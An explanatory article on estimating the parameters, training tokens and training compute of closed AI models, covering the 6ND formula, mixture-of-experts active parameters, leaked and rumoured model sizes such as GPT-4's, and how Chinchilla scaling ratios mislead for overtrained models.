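# Estimating the size, training data and training compute of undisclosed AI models

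## What must be known to estimate training compute, and what developers withhold

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Researchers measure it in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. For a large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, the total depends almost entirely on how many parameters the model has (the numerical weights that training adjusts) and how many tokens it processes during training (pieces of text, each a word or part of one). The developers of most leading closed models, which customers can use but cannot download, publish neither number. Outsiders therefore have to estimate training compute, often by estimating these two numbers first.

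### The 6ND rule

The standard formula is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters that take part in processing each token, and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from counting operations: each token needs one multiplication and one addition per parameter on the way forward through the model, when it predicts the next token, and about twice that on the way back, when the training procedure works out how to change each weight. The derivation appears in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). A few months later Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, applied it to OpenAI's GPT-3. With 174.6 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens they arrived at 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP.

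The formula leaves out attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the tokens before it. Brown and colleagues estimate that attention accounts for less than 10% of the total compute for the models they examined. Its share grows with the length of text the model handles at once, but stays small as long as the model's internal width is greater than about a twelfth of that length. GPT-3, with a width of 12,288 and a text window of 2,048 tokens, is far above this threshold. Training on very long texts would need a correction, but for undisclosed models an error of 10% is trivial next to the uncertainty about N and D.

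Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is a convenient test of the formula because Meta published both inputs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens. Six times 405 billion times 15.6 trillion is 3.79 × 10²⁵, and Meta's own figure is 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta may well have used the same formula, so the match confirms the arithmetic more than the method.

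Training compute depends on both the number of parameters and the number of training tokens, so a model's size alone can be badly misleading. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, lists 6ND figures for small open models, including Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens. GPT-3 is about 22 times larger, yet Qwen3-8B took more than five times as much compute to train.

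### Total and active parameters

Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, so every token passes through all of its weights. Many other models use a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel blocks of weights. Such a model has a total parameter count, which includes all of its weights, and an active parameter count, which includes only the weights that process any one token. The N in the 6ND rule is the active count.

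DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, shows how the design works. Its mixture-of-experts layers score each token against every "routed" expert, keep the few experts with the highest scores, and add their outputs together, weighted by score. A few "shared" experts process every token. The other experts do nothing for that token, though they may process the next one. During training, DeepSeek continually adjusted the selection so that no expert received far more tokens than the rest. All the experts are therefore trained, and all take up memory, but the arithmetic per token stays small.

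The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 671 billion total parameters, 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens. The 6ND rule yields 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP when N is the active parameter count. Using the total count instead yields 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 18 times too high. That error would put DeepSeek-V3 well above Llama 3.1 405B, even though Llama took more than eleven times as much compute.

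| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters (N) | Training tokens (D) | 6ND, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |

A model's total parameter count is easy to confuse with the number of parameters it uses for each token, because people often quote one figure without saying which it is. If nobody knows how sparse a model is, a rumour that it has "a trillion parameters" leaves its training compute uncertain by a factor of ten or more. The research institute Epoch AI keeps the largest public database of such figures. Its "Parameters" column counts all the learnable weights in a model, so multiplying that column by the training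 tokens and by six overestimates training compute for a mixture-of-experts model.

### What D counts

D is the number of tokens the model processes during training. If a developer runs a text through the model three times, its tokens count three times. The developer's dataset can contain more or fewer than D tokens.

GPT-3 is again the best-documented example. Brown and colleagues assembled five collections of text totaling about 499 billion tokens, then trained on 300 billion. They deliberately sampled the better collections more often. Training went through Wikipedia (3 billion tokens) 3.4 times and a set of web pages called WebText2 (19 billion) 2.9 times, but covered less than half of the filtered Common Crawl, a huge scrape of the web that made up 410 billion tokens of the pool. Using the pool's size as D would overestimate GPT-3's compute by two thirds. If a developer instead makes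 four full passes over a small dataset, D is four times the dataset's size, and using the dataset's size as D would underestimate compute.

Figures in bytes are even less informative. The Common Crawl text for GPT-3 came to 45 terabytes compressed before filtering and 570 gigabytes after, so an outsider who knew only the first number would have learned almost nothing about D.

The 6ND rule normally covers pre-training, the main run on a large body of text, but not post-training, the later tuning that turns the result into a usable assistant. Post-training added little for DeepSeek-V3, taking 5,000 of 2.788 million chip-hours, compared with 2.664 million for pre-training and 119,000 for an extension to longer texts. That total excludes DeepSeek's earlier research and trial runs. A developer that does extensive post-training, such as long reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward),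 uses substantial compute that pre-training's N and D do not capture.

### How disclosure stopped

In 2020, Brown and colleagues published GPT-3's parameter count, token count, data composition and a calculation of its training compute, which was not unusual at the time. For its next major model, OpenAI withheld the size, hardware, training compute and dataset construction, citing competition and the safety implications of large models in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The report's charts plot the performance of smaller models against their training compute, but OpenAI rescaled the axis so that GPT-4 equals 1. They show that OpenAI forecast some of GPT-4's results from models trained with a thousandth of its compute or less, but they give no way to convert these relative values into FLOP.

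Meta and DeepSeek both published full figures in 2024, as the cases above show, but frontier developers have since tended to disclose less. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from the university's institute for human-centred AI, lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the developers that no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive models. Published figures have therefore become a poor guide to frontier models. Reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, but Stanford HAI warns that this probably understates real growth, because the companies with the largest models have stopped reporting.

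A second survey, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), gave 13 developers scores out of 100 for how much they disclose about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data and training compute were among the most opaque topics. The size of the drop should be treated with some caution because the team rewrote many indicators between the two editions and added companies it had not scored before. A clearer sign of declining disclosure is that AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer and one of the top three scorers, disclosed training compute of 6.00 × 10²³ FLOP in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025.

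Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can count its parameters and usually work out how many are active, but the weights don't show how many tokens it was trained on. Wan and colleagues gave DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential developers of open models, an average score of only 30. An undisclosed model here means one whose developer withholds the parameter count, the token count or both.

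Researchers need the missing training compute figures to study how fast AI is growing and how much of its progress comes from scale. Regulators need them because some laws impose extra duties on models trained with more than a set amount of compute. Stanford HAI takes its compute trends from Epoch AI's data, and Epoch AI says the UK government also cites its research. Much public discussion about the scale of AI therefore depends on one organisation's estimates.

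### Epoch AI's database and its order of preference

Epoch AI, which started in 2021, has a database of 3,731 models dating back to 1950, according to its documentation. The database has a parameter count for 64% of the models and a training compute figure for 38%. It has the number of passes over the data, which is needed to turn a dataset size into D, for only 22%. In many entries, staff notes explain how they reached a number, so readers can check or dispute individual estimates.

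Epoch AI follows an order of preference when it fills in training compute:

1. If the developer reports the compute, Epoch enters that figure.
2. If not, and if enough is known about the architecture and the data, Epoch counts the operations. For a language model this amounts to the 6ND rule, with dataset size times number of passes as D and with only the active experts in N.
3. If the count is impossible, Epoch multiplies the number of chips by the training time and by the speed at which the chips worked.
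4. If details of all these kinds are scarce, Epoch compares the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known.

Epoch ranks the count above the hardware method because the hardware method depends on utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. Developers seldom publish utilisation (the database has the standard measure for 63 models, about 2%), so an estimate from hardware usually has to assume a value. Epoch considers 30% to 50% typical for large runs.

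Epoch's entry for Llama 2 70B, an earlier Meta model, includes both calculations. Meta reported 1,720,320 hours on Nvidia A100 chips, which comes to 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP at an assumed utilisation of 40%. The count, from 70 billion parameters and one pass over 2 trillion tokens, comes to 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The two differ by only 9%, but the hardware estimate, unlike the count, depends on the assumed utilisation. It would have been 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP at 30% and 9.7 × 10²³ FLOP at 50%.

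This ranking is of limited help for undisclosed models because its top two methods need the numbers that developers withhold. An analyst can still use the 6ND rule with guesses for N and D, but the result may well be worse than an estimate based on a decent report about the hardware. Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 rests on secondhand reporting about the chips and the length of the training run, and Epoch labels it "Speculative".

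### Which evidence bears on which number

Most evidence about N comes from observing the model in use. The speed at which a model produces text and the price its developer charges depend largely on how many weights the chips have to process for each token, so both are evidence about active parameters. Carefully chosen queries through a model's public API can reveal some of its internal dimensions, which narrows down N but doesn't determine it. The number of obscure facts a model has memorised is better evidence about total parameters than active ones, since any expert can store facts whether or not a given token passes through it. To estimate N from the total, an analyst also has to guess what share of the weights is active.

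D leaves much less trace in the finished model. Analysts mostly infer it from N, either by looking at comparable models with published figures or by assuming a ratio, such as the roughly 20 tokens per parameter that *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) made standard. If D is a fixed multiple of N, estimated compute rises with the square of N, so an estimate of N that is double the true value makes the compute estimate four times too high.

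Hardware, cost and benchmark scores give evidence about the product of a model's parameter count (N) and its number of training tokens (D), but they cannot separate the two, because a model with half the parameters and twice the tokens takes the same compute. If one factor is known, the other can be calculated from the compute. For example, dividing Llama 3.1 405B's 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP by six times its 405 billion parameters gives its 15.6 trillion training tokens. Leaks and executives' statements can concern N, D or the product, and it is not always clear which one a leaked number refers to.

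## Leaked figures, accidental disclosures and executives' statements

Many of the sizes that people quote for closed models look exact: 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4, 200 billion for its successor GPT-4o, 5 trillion for Anthropic's Claude Opus. The developers published none of these numbers. They come from leaks, from papers written at other companies, from rival executives and from independent analysts, and some are much better than others. Before putting such a number into the 6ND rule, an analyst should ask:

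- Did the person who gave the figure have access to it, for example through a job at the developer or an internal document?
- Did that person have a reason to make the model look larger or smaller?
- Does the figure count total or active parameters?
- Which version of the model does it describe?
- If two reports agree, did their authors get the number separately, or did one copy the other?

### The GPT-4 leak

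In June 2023 George Hotz, who founded the self-driving company Comma.ai and did not work at OpenAI, claimed that GPT-4 had eight experts with 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in all. Soumith Chintala, a co-founder of the PyTorch software project, replied that he "might have heard the same" and that people passed such information around without wanting to say it out loud. OpenAI made no statement, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023).

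A much fuller account followed on 10 July from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry. Patel and Wong (2023), in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, wrote that they had gathered their information "from many sources". The free part of the article names none of them and gives the size only as larger than 1 trillion parameters. Within a day, people had copied the details from the paid part to Twitter and Pastebin. As The Decoder summarised them, GPT-4 had:

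- about 1.8 trillion parameters in total, across 120 layers
- 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, two of which process any given token
- about 13 trillion training tokens of text and code, plus another 2 trillion or so for fine-tuning the version that reads images
- a training cost of about $63 million.

Accounts of the leak usually give an active parameter count of 280 billion. Two experts hold 222 billion parameters, so the other 58 billion would be weights used for every token, such as those for attention. Adding 58 billion to the 1,776 billion in all 16 experts gives 1.83 trillion, which fits the leaked total, so the figures are at least consistent with one another.

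Six times 280 billion times 13 trillion is 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Klu's *Everything We Know About GPT-4*, a guide from a software vendor, has nearly the same value, 2.15 × 10²⁵. But the result depends heavily on which parameter count the analyst takes from the leak:

| Parameters assumed to process each token | N | 6ND with 13 trillion tokens, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts of 111 billion, nothing else | 222 billion | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
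| The usual active count | 280 billion | 2.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Two of Hotz's 220-billion experts | 440 billion | 3.4 × 10²⁵ |
| All parameters (a mistake for this design) | 1.8 trillion | 1.4 × 10²⁶ |

The highest value is eight times the lowest, even though everyone involved agrees that GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion parameters. (Hotz's account, as reported, doesn't include how many of the eight experts process each token, so the 440 billion is only an illustration.)

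The Decoder wrote that the SemiAnalysis report confirmed most of what Hotz and others had already shared. The two accounts agree on the total number of parameters but not on the design, which suggests that SemiAnalysis did not just copy Hotz. But two experts in SemiAnalysis's design have 222 billion parameters between them, almost exactly the size of one expert in Hotz's, so Hotz may have heard a garbled version of the same information. If so, both accounts go back to one source, and their agreement is evidence that the rumour was passed on fairly intact, not that it was true.

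Patel and Wong also argued, in a way readers can check, that if GPT-4 had over a trillion parameters, it had to be sparse, like a mixture of experts. To generate each token, the chips have to load every weight that the token uses. By Patel and Wong's calculation, a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips cannot run a dense trillion-parameter model at 33 tokens per second, roughly what a very fast reader needs. OpenAI was serving GPT-4 at human reading speed on older A100 chips, for $0.06 per 1,000 tokens. The argument is good, but it is not evidence that GPT-4 was that large, since a dense model of 200 billion parameters would also have been fast enough.

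As the leaked figures spread, people dropped the hedges. The Twitter thread that publicised the leak used the words "We believe it has a total of ~1.8 trillion parameters", which still appear in *GPT reverse engineering*, a set of online study notes. The Decoder's summary omits "we believe", and Klu's guide gives "over 1.8 trillion" instead of "about 1.8 trillion". Klu also lists the hardware as about 25,000 A100 chips running for 90 to 100 days. Epoch AI's hardware-based figure for GPT-4 rests on such reporting, so it may not be independent of the leak.

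In March 2024, eight months after the SemiAnalysis article, Nvidia used a mixture-of-experts "GPT" with 1.8 trillion parameters as an example at its annual developer conference. Many people took this as confirmation, but it should not be treated as a second source for the total. The number had been public since the previous summer, and Nvidia could have taken it from the press when it needed a realistic large model for comparing its chips. Nvidia does sell OpenAI its chips and may well know what runs on them, and it would have little reason to choose a number it knew to be wrong. The example gives no support to the 280 billion active parameters or the 13 trillion tokens, which determine training compute.

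### PaLM 2 and Google's internal documents

Google launched PaLM 2 in May 2023 without giving its size. A week later CNBC reported, citing internal documents, that the model had 340 billion parameters and was trained on 3.6 trillion tokens. PaLM 2's predecessor, PaLM, had 540 billion parameters and 780 billion training tokens, according to Computing's *Google's new AI training data fivefold larger than predecessors*, which relayed CNBC's report. The 6ND rule gives 7.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for PaLM 2 and 2.5 × 10²⁴ for PaLM, so the smaller model took almost three times as much compute.

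Internal documents are generally better evidence than industry talk, because a developer writes them for staff who need the correct number and has little reason to mislead them. Even a genuine document may describe a plan that the developer later changed, or only one of several models. PaLM 2 is a family of models in different sizes, and Computing's article doesn't specify which of them has 340 billion parameters. The comparison with the 540-billion-parameter PaLM suggests it is the largest.

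The leaked figures are consistent with two of Google's public statements about PaLM 2. Google described it as smaller than PaLM, with "fewer parameters to serve", and its technical report said that the largest PaLM 2 took more training compute than the largest PaLM. The figures fit less well with Google's claim to have used compute-optimal scaling, in which model and dataset grow in proportion. They imply 10.6 tokens per parameter, about half the usual 20, although PaLM had only 1.4. This mismatch is weak evidence against the figures, because the best ratio depends on the data and the model, and Google may have found a different one.

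Secondary reports of the leak introduced errors. Computing presented the 3.6 trillion tokens as casting doubt on a claim by Google that PaLM 2 used a smaller training dataset. Google had in fact said that the model was smaller and the dataset larger, so the figure did not contradict it. The Memo's *PaLM 2 release* (2023), an issue of a newsletter by the independent analyst Alan D. Thompson, lists both figures as "confirmed by CNBC", although CNBC only reported them and only Google could confirm them.

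### CodeFusion: a number from a magazine article

At least two Microsoft papers have given sizes for OpenAI models that the researchers had taken from the web. Readers tend to assume that such figures come from inside knowledge, because Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI and runs OpenAI's models in its own data centres.

*CodeFusion* (Singh, Cambronero and colleagues, 2023), posted to a preprint server on 26 October 2023, presented a small model for writing code and compared it with much larger ones. It listed GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model behind ChatGPT at the time, at 20 billion parameters, which was surprising because GPT-3 had 175 billion. Four days later the authors withdrew the paper. On 1 November they explained that the figure was "inappropriately sourced conjecture" from a single web article, which they had not cited, and that they had no direct knowledge of the model's size.

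In *Clearing up confusion*, a software developer who writes as SomeOddCodeGuy followed the link in the withdrawal notice to a Forbes article from February 2023. The article stated in passing that ChatGPT was smaller than GPT-3, "20 billion vs. 175 billion parameters". It was describing ChatGPT in general, and it appeared before OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo. Even if the figure was right at the time, it might not apply to the model in Microsoft's comparison.

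Some people nevertheless took the withdrawal as a sign that Microsoft had accidentally disclosed real information. A year later, Thompson (2024), in an analysis of OpenAI's o1 model, still described the 20 billion figure as "revealed" in a paper that Microsoft then quickly withdrew. The authors had pointed to an eight-month-old public article containing the same number, which is a much simpler explanation than a leak, although a company would also withdraw a paper that contained a real secret. The figure could still be right, but the paper gives no reason to think that Microsoft had vouched for it.

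Microsoft's website still lists *CODEFUSION* (2023) as a presentation at a language-technology conference. According to the Korean blogger xdots (2023), the copy there gives ChatGPT's size as "Unknown". The figure of 20 billion parameters now appears mostly in reports about the paper, which no longer contains it.

### MEDEC: how an estimate becomes a leak

In December 2024 Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues (2024), in *MEDEC*, tested how well language models find and correct errors in clinical notes. The authors work at Microsoft and the University of Washington. To help readers interpret the scores, they gave approximate sizes for most of the models:

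| Model | Parameters given in MEDEC |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 8 billion |
| o1-mini | 100 billion |
| ChatGPT | 175 billion |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 175 billion |
| GPT-4o | 200 billion |
| o1-preview | 300 billion |
| GPT-4 | 1.76 trillion |

In the January 2025 revision, Ben Abacha and colleagues write that they took the model sizes "from public articles only", "cannot vouch for their accuracy", and include them only to put the models' performance in context. A footnote lists five web addresses.

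Other details in MEDEC suggest that its figures did not come from inside knowledge. Its 1.76 trillion parameters for GPT-4 is Hotz's total from June 2023, and its 175 billion for ChatGPT is the published size of GPT-3. MEDEC labels GPT-4o mini with a May 2024 version that belongs to the full-size GPT-4o. It gives no size for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash but lists it in the results table under a heading for models of about 100 to 300 billion parameters. Its figure for ChatGPT is almost nine times the one in the withdrawn CodeFusion paper, although Microsoft researchers wrote both papers.

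The first address in the footnote is Thompson's analysis of o1, which he published in September 2024 and updated that December. Thompson noted there that OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for o1-preview and $15 for GPT-4o. He interpreted the fourfold difference as the cost of longer reasoning on a model of the same size, and concluded: "If GPT-4o is 200B Dense, then o1 could also be 200B Dense". The 200 billion is an assumption in this sentence, not a result. Thompson was open about that. He wrote that he had made "bold assumptions" with "no inside information" and that any such estimate was speculative. (The 300 billion for o1-preview doesn't match his figure, so MEDEC's authors presumably found it on one of the other pages.)

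Later writers left out the caveats. In April 2025, Kellogg (2025) announced in *Bluesky Thread* that a medical paper from Microsoft "lists the previously unknown model sizes" of popular closed models, and repeated the list, three months after the paper's authors had written that they could not vouch for it. *The LLM Parameter Lie*, a newsletter article about models in 2026, attributes the figure of 300 billion parameters for o1-preview to "Microsoft research estimates". It still calls the figure an estimate but credits Microsoft with making it. At least one commenter in an online argument has claimed that Microsoft leaked the size of GPT-4o, citing MEDEC as the leak and Epoch AI's estimate as support.

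The figure of 200 billion parameters for GPT-4o appears in Thompson's article, in MEDEC, in Kellogg's post and in a comment thread. It probably has only one source, which gives it conditionally, in a sentence that starts with "if". An analyst who finds all four may mistake them for independent sources that agree.

Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* also estimates that GPT-4o has about 200 billion parameters. It makes its own calculation from the model's speed and price, but scales down from GPT-4's leaked size, so if the leak is wrong, the estimate is wrong too. Thompson (2026), describing how he compiles his public table of model sizes, calls Epoch's figure a "useful external check" on his own 200 billion for o1. Epoch's figure is for GPT-4o, so it supports his number only if the two models are the same size, which he had already assumed.

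### Executives on their own models and on rivals'

Executives have the best access to their own company's figures. In November 2025 Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, told an investment conference that its upcoming Grok 5 model would have 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as Grok 3 or Grok 4 (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026*). In April 2026 he said a later model, Grok 4.20, had 0.5 trillion. In June he announced that Grok 4.5 used a new base model of 1.5 trillion parameters. NDTV Profit's *Elon Musk Unveils Grok 4.5 Private Beta, Claims AI Rivals Claude Opus* (2026) reports that this was about three times the size of the model then handling Grok's traffic on X, which had 0.5 trillion parameters, the same figure Musk had given in April.

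These figures are probably about right for the models that existed when Musk spoke. He had reason to impress investors, and told them that Grok 5 would be the smartest AI in the world "by a significant margin", but he had little to gain by inventing sizes for models already in use. Grok 5 was still in training, so the 6 trillion figure was closer to a plan than a measurement.

Model versions with similar names can differ greatly in size. According to Musk, Grok 4 has 3 trillion parameters, Grok 4.20 has 0.5 trillion and Grok 4.5 has 1.5 trillion, so using the Grok 4 figure for Grok 4.20 would overestimate its size by a factor of six.

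Musk's April statement also gave sizes for two rival models, 1 trillion parameters for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and 5 trillion for Claude Opus. These figures deserve much less trust than his figure for Grok, because he has no known access to Anthropic's internal information. He may have heard something reliable, since researchers move between the companies and talk to one another, but he may also have been guessing from speed and price. The comparison flatters his own product, as it makes Grok 4.20 half the size of Sonnet and a tenth the size of Opus. It is also unclear which Opus he meant. Anthropic had released Opus 4, 4.1, 4.5 and 4.6 by then, and they may not all be the same size.

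Even if the figure of 5 trillion parameters is correct, it is of little use for estimating training compute unless the share active for each token is also known. DeepSeek-V3 uses 5.5% of its parameters for each token, and GPT-4 used about 16% if the leak is right. Those shares would give a 5-trillion-parameter model between 275 billion and 780 billion active parameters. Musk also gave no token count for any of these models, so both N (active parameters) and D (training tokens) in the 6ND rule would be guesses.

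It is hard to find a second source for the Opus figure that is clearly independent of Musk. Thompson lists Claude Opus 4.6 at about 5 trillion, in a document that he dates to April 2026 and updated in June. He doesn't explain how he reached that number, but he says his estimates draw on prices, test scores, available hardware, executives' public comments, rumours and private contacts at several AI companies, and that these contacts sometimes shape an entry directly. Some of his estimates may therefore be leaks and others may repeat what an executive said, and readers of the table can't tell which.

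Thompson offers the Grok models as proof that his approach works. He had estimated both Grok 3 and Grok 4 at about 3 trillion parameters before Musk gave the same figure in November 2025, and he counts this as two matches. It is a good result, but Musk said that both were based on one 3-trillion-parameter model, so Thompson had only one size to estimate. He also chose this example from a table of more than 800 models.

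### Analysts' asides

In July 2026 Dylan Patel, who co-wrote the SemiAnalysis article on GPT-4, said that GPT-4o had about 600 billion parameters, three times the figure in MEDEC. Patel has spent years collecting information from people in the industry, so his figure is more credible than one from an anonymous post. But he mentioned it in passing, more than two years after OpenAI released GPT-4o, and gave no working that others could check.

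It is also unclear how far the remark conflicts with the lower figure, because Thompson's 200 billion was for a dense model and Patel may have meant the total size of a mixture-of-experts model. If he did, and GPT-4o used the same share of its weights as the leaked GPT-4, it would use about 93 billion parameters per token. Training it would then have taken less than half as much compute as training Thompson's dense model on the same number of tokens, despite its larger total size. If Patel meant a dense model, training it would have taken three times as much compute as training Thompson's.

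A third figure for GPT-4o is almost certainly a mistake. *GPT-4o (11-20)*, an entry in LLM Reference's online catalogue of models, gives the November 2024 version 1.76 trillion parameters, written as "8x222B MoE". This is the rumoured size of GPT-4, a different model. The entry appears to combine the two versions of that rumour, with eight experts as in Hotz's version and 222 billion parameters in each, the combined size of two experts in SemiAnalysis's.

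Figures as poorly supported as these can end up in databases of training compute. Epoch AI has an entry for GLM-4, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, which had published a training token count of 10 trillion but no parameter count. The Epoch researcher found a speculative figure of 200 billion parameters on another website, noted that it had no source, and judged it plausible. Multiplying 6 by 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens gave 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which the researcher graded "Likely", meaning within a factor of ten either way. With 150 billion parameters, the result would have been 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The researcher's note explains all of this, but the explanation is lost when someone copies only the compute figure.

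## Inferring training tokens from scaling ratios and comparable models

Zhipu AI published a token count for GLM-4 but no parameter count. More often, outsiders know the parameter count and have to infer the token count, either from a standard ratio of tokens to parameters or from the published counts of similar open models. The ratio is easier to apply and used to work fairly well, but it is usually far too low for recent models.

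### The Chinchilla ratio

The standard ratio comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, in which researchers at the AI company DeepMind studied how to split a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more training tokens. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They recorded each model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token.

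One analysis used nine compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, with models of many sizes trained on each. Models of intermediate size did best, because the smallest lacked the capacity to learn much and the largest used up the budget after too few tokens. As the budget grew, the best model size and number of tokens grew at about the same rate, so the ratio stayed at roughly 20 tokens per parameter.

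DeepMind then tested the result by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This used the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on a broad set of exam questions, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

For an outsider, the attraction of a fixed ratio is that it removes one of the two unknowns in the 6ND rule. If D = 20N, then

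C ≈ 6 × N × 20N = 120N²

and any one of the three quantities gives the other two. A model with 100 billion parameters would have 2 trillion training tokens and take 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the analyst knows only that training took 10²⁵ FLOP, dividing by 120 and taking the square root gives about 290 billion parameters, and so 5.8 trillion tokens.

DeepMind's own table lists nearly the same values, 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and 5.9 trillion tokens, for a 280-billion-parameter model. Elsewhere in the paper, the team recommends 6.8 trillion tokens for a model of that size, or 24 per parameter, so the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter was always approximate.

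### What the replication corrected

DeepMind also fitted a formula to its results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, and E is the part that no model can remove because text is partly unpredictable. Of the other two terms, one shrinks as the model grows and the other as it trains on more tokens. Minimising L for a given compute budget, 6ND, gives the best N and D.

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI tried to reproduce this fit. They didn't have the raw results, so they reconstructed them from a chart in DeepMind's paper. Each dot's position gave a model's size and compute, and its colour gave the loss. They fitted the formula to 240 of the reconstructed runs.

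They found that DeepMind's published formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted both DeepMind's other analyses and the Chinchilla model itself. DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early, because the team had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. The paper also rounded one exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, enough to distort the formula's predictions. The corrected fit is

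L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

and it implies about 20 tokens per parameter, like the other analyses. An analyst who had relied on the faulty formula would have given a 100-billion-parameter model 7 trillion tokens instead of 2 trillion, and 3.5 times as much compute.

The replication also showed that DeepMind had been too confident. DeepMind reported a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that governs how fast the best model size grows with compute. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such a narrow range would take about 600,000 training runs, and their own range is about fifty times wider.

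So 20 tokens per parameter summarizes DeepMind's experiments well, but it is less clear that the ratio applies to other data. Besiroglu and colleagues mention a later study that also found that parameters and tokens should grow roughly in proportion, but with a lower optimal ratio of tokens to parameters when the text was of higher quality.

### Overtraining

A bigger problem is that developers have good reasons to ignore the ratio. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for getting the lowest training loss from a fixed training budget. Developers pay for training once but pay to run the model every time someone uses it, and a smaller model is cheaper to run. Many developers therefore overtrain a smaller model, using many more tokens than the ratio suggests.

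By the corrected formula, a 50-billion-parameter model trained on about 5.2 trillion tokens reaches the same loss as a 100-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion. Training the smaller model takes 31% more compute. But processing a token, whether input or output, takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, so the smaller model saves 10¹¹ FLOP on each one. After it has processed about 3.7 trillion tokens for users, the smaller model has used less compute overall.

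Shrinking the model further, to 25 billion parameters, would require about 44 trillion training tokens and 5.4 times the original training compute. The smaller model would make up for the extra training compute only after about 36 trillion tokens of use. That could still be worthwhile for the developer of a popular chatbot, but not for one with few customers.

The table uses developers' published figures for disclosed models to show how far developers have moved from the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. The last two columns give the error from assuming that ratio, first when estimating training compute from a known N, then when estimating N from known training compute.

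| Model | Active parameters (N) | Training tokens (D) | Tokens per active parameter | Compute too low by | N too high by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 1.9× | 1.4× |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 400 | 20× | 4.5× |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 480 | 24× | 4.9× |
| GLM-5 | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 710 | 36× | 6.0× |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 1,600 | 82× | 9.0× |
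| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 | 94× | 9.7× |
| Llama 4 Scout | 17 billion | 40 trillion | 2,400 | 118× | 11× |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 4,500 | 225× | 15× |

Kimi K2 is a 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and GLM-5 is Zhipu's 2026 successor to the GLM-4 line. Both are mixtures of experts, as are DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Scout and the larger Qwen3 model.

Only Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in its family, is anywhere near 20 tokens per parameter. Small models are the furthest away because developers build them to be cheap to run. The ratio is therefore least suited to closed models sold as the fast, inexpensive option.

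An analyst who starts from compute makes smaller errors, because an error in the ratio of tokens to parameters changes the estimated parameter count only by its square root. For older models, assuming 20 tokens per parameter gives estimates that are too high. GPT-3 had 1.7 tokens per parameter, so an estimate of its training compute based on its parameter count and a ratio of 20 would be almost 12 times too high.

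### A higher ratio for sparse models

A developer should train a mixture of experts on more tokens per active parameter than a dense model, even if they care only about training loss and not about the cost of serving users. This explains some of the gap in the table.

In *Parameters vs FLOPs*, Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025) trained mixture-of-experts models at Apple with fixed compute budgets, varying model size and the share of experts inactive for each token. At every budget, as this share increased, the optimal model had more total parameters and fewer active ones. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) reports the same pattern from separate training runs at five budgets.

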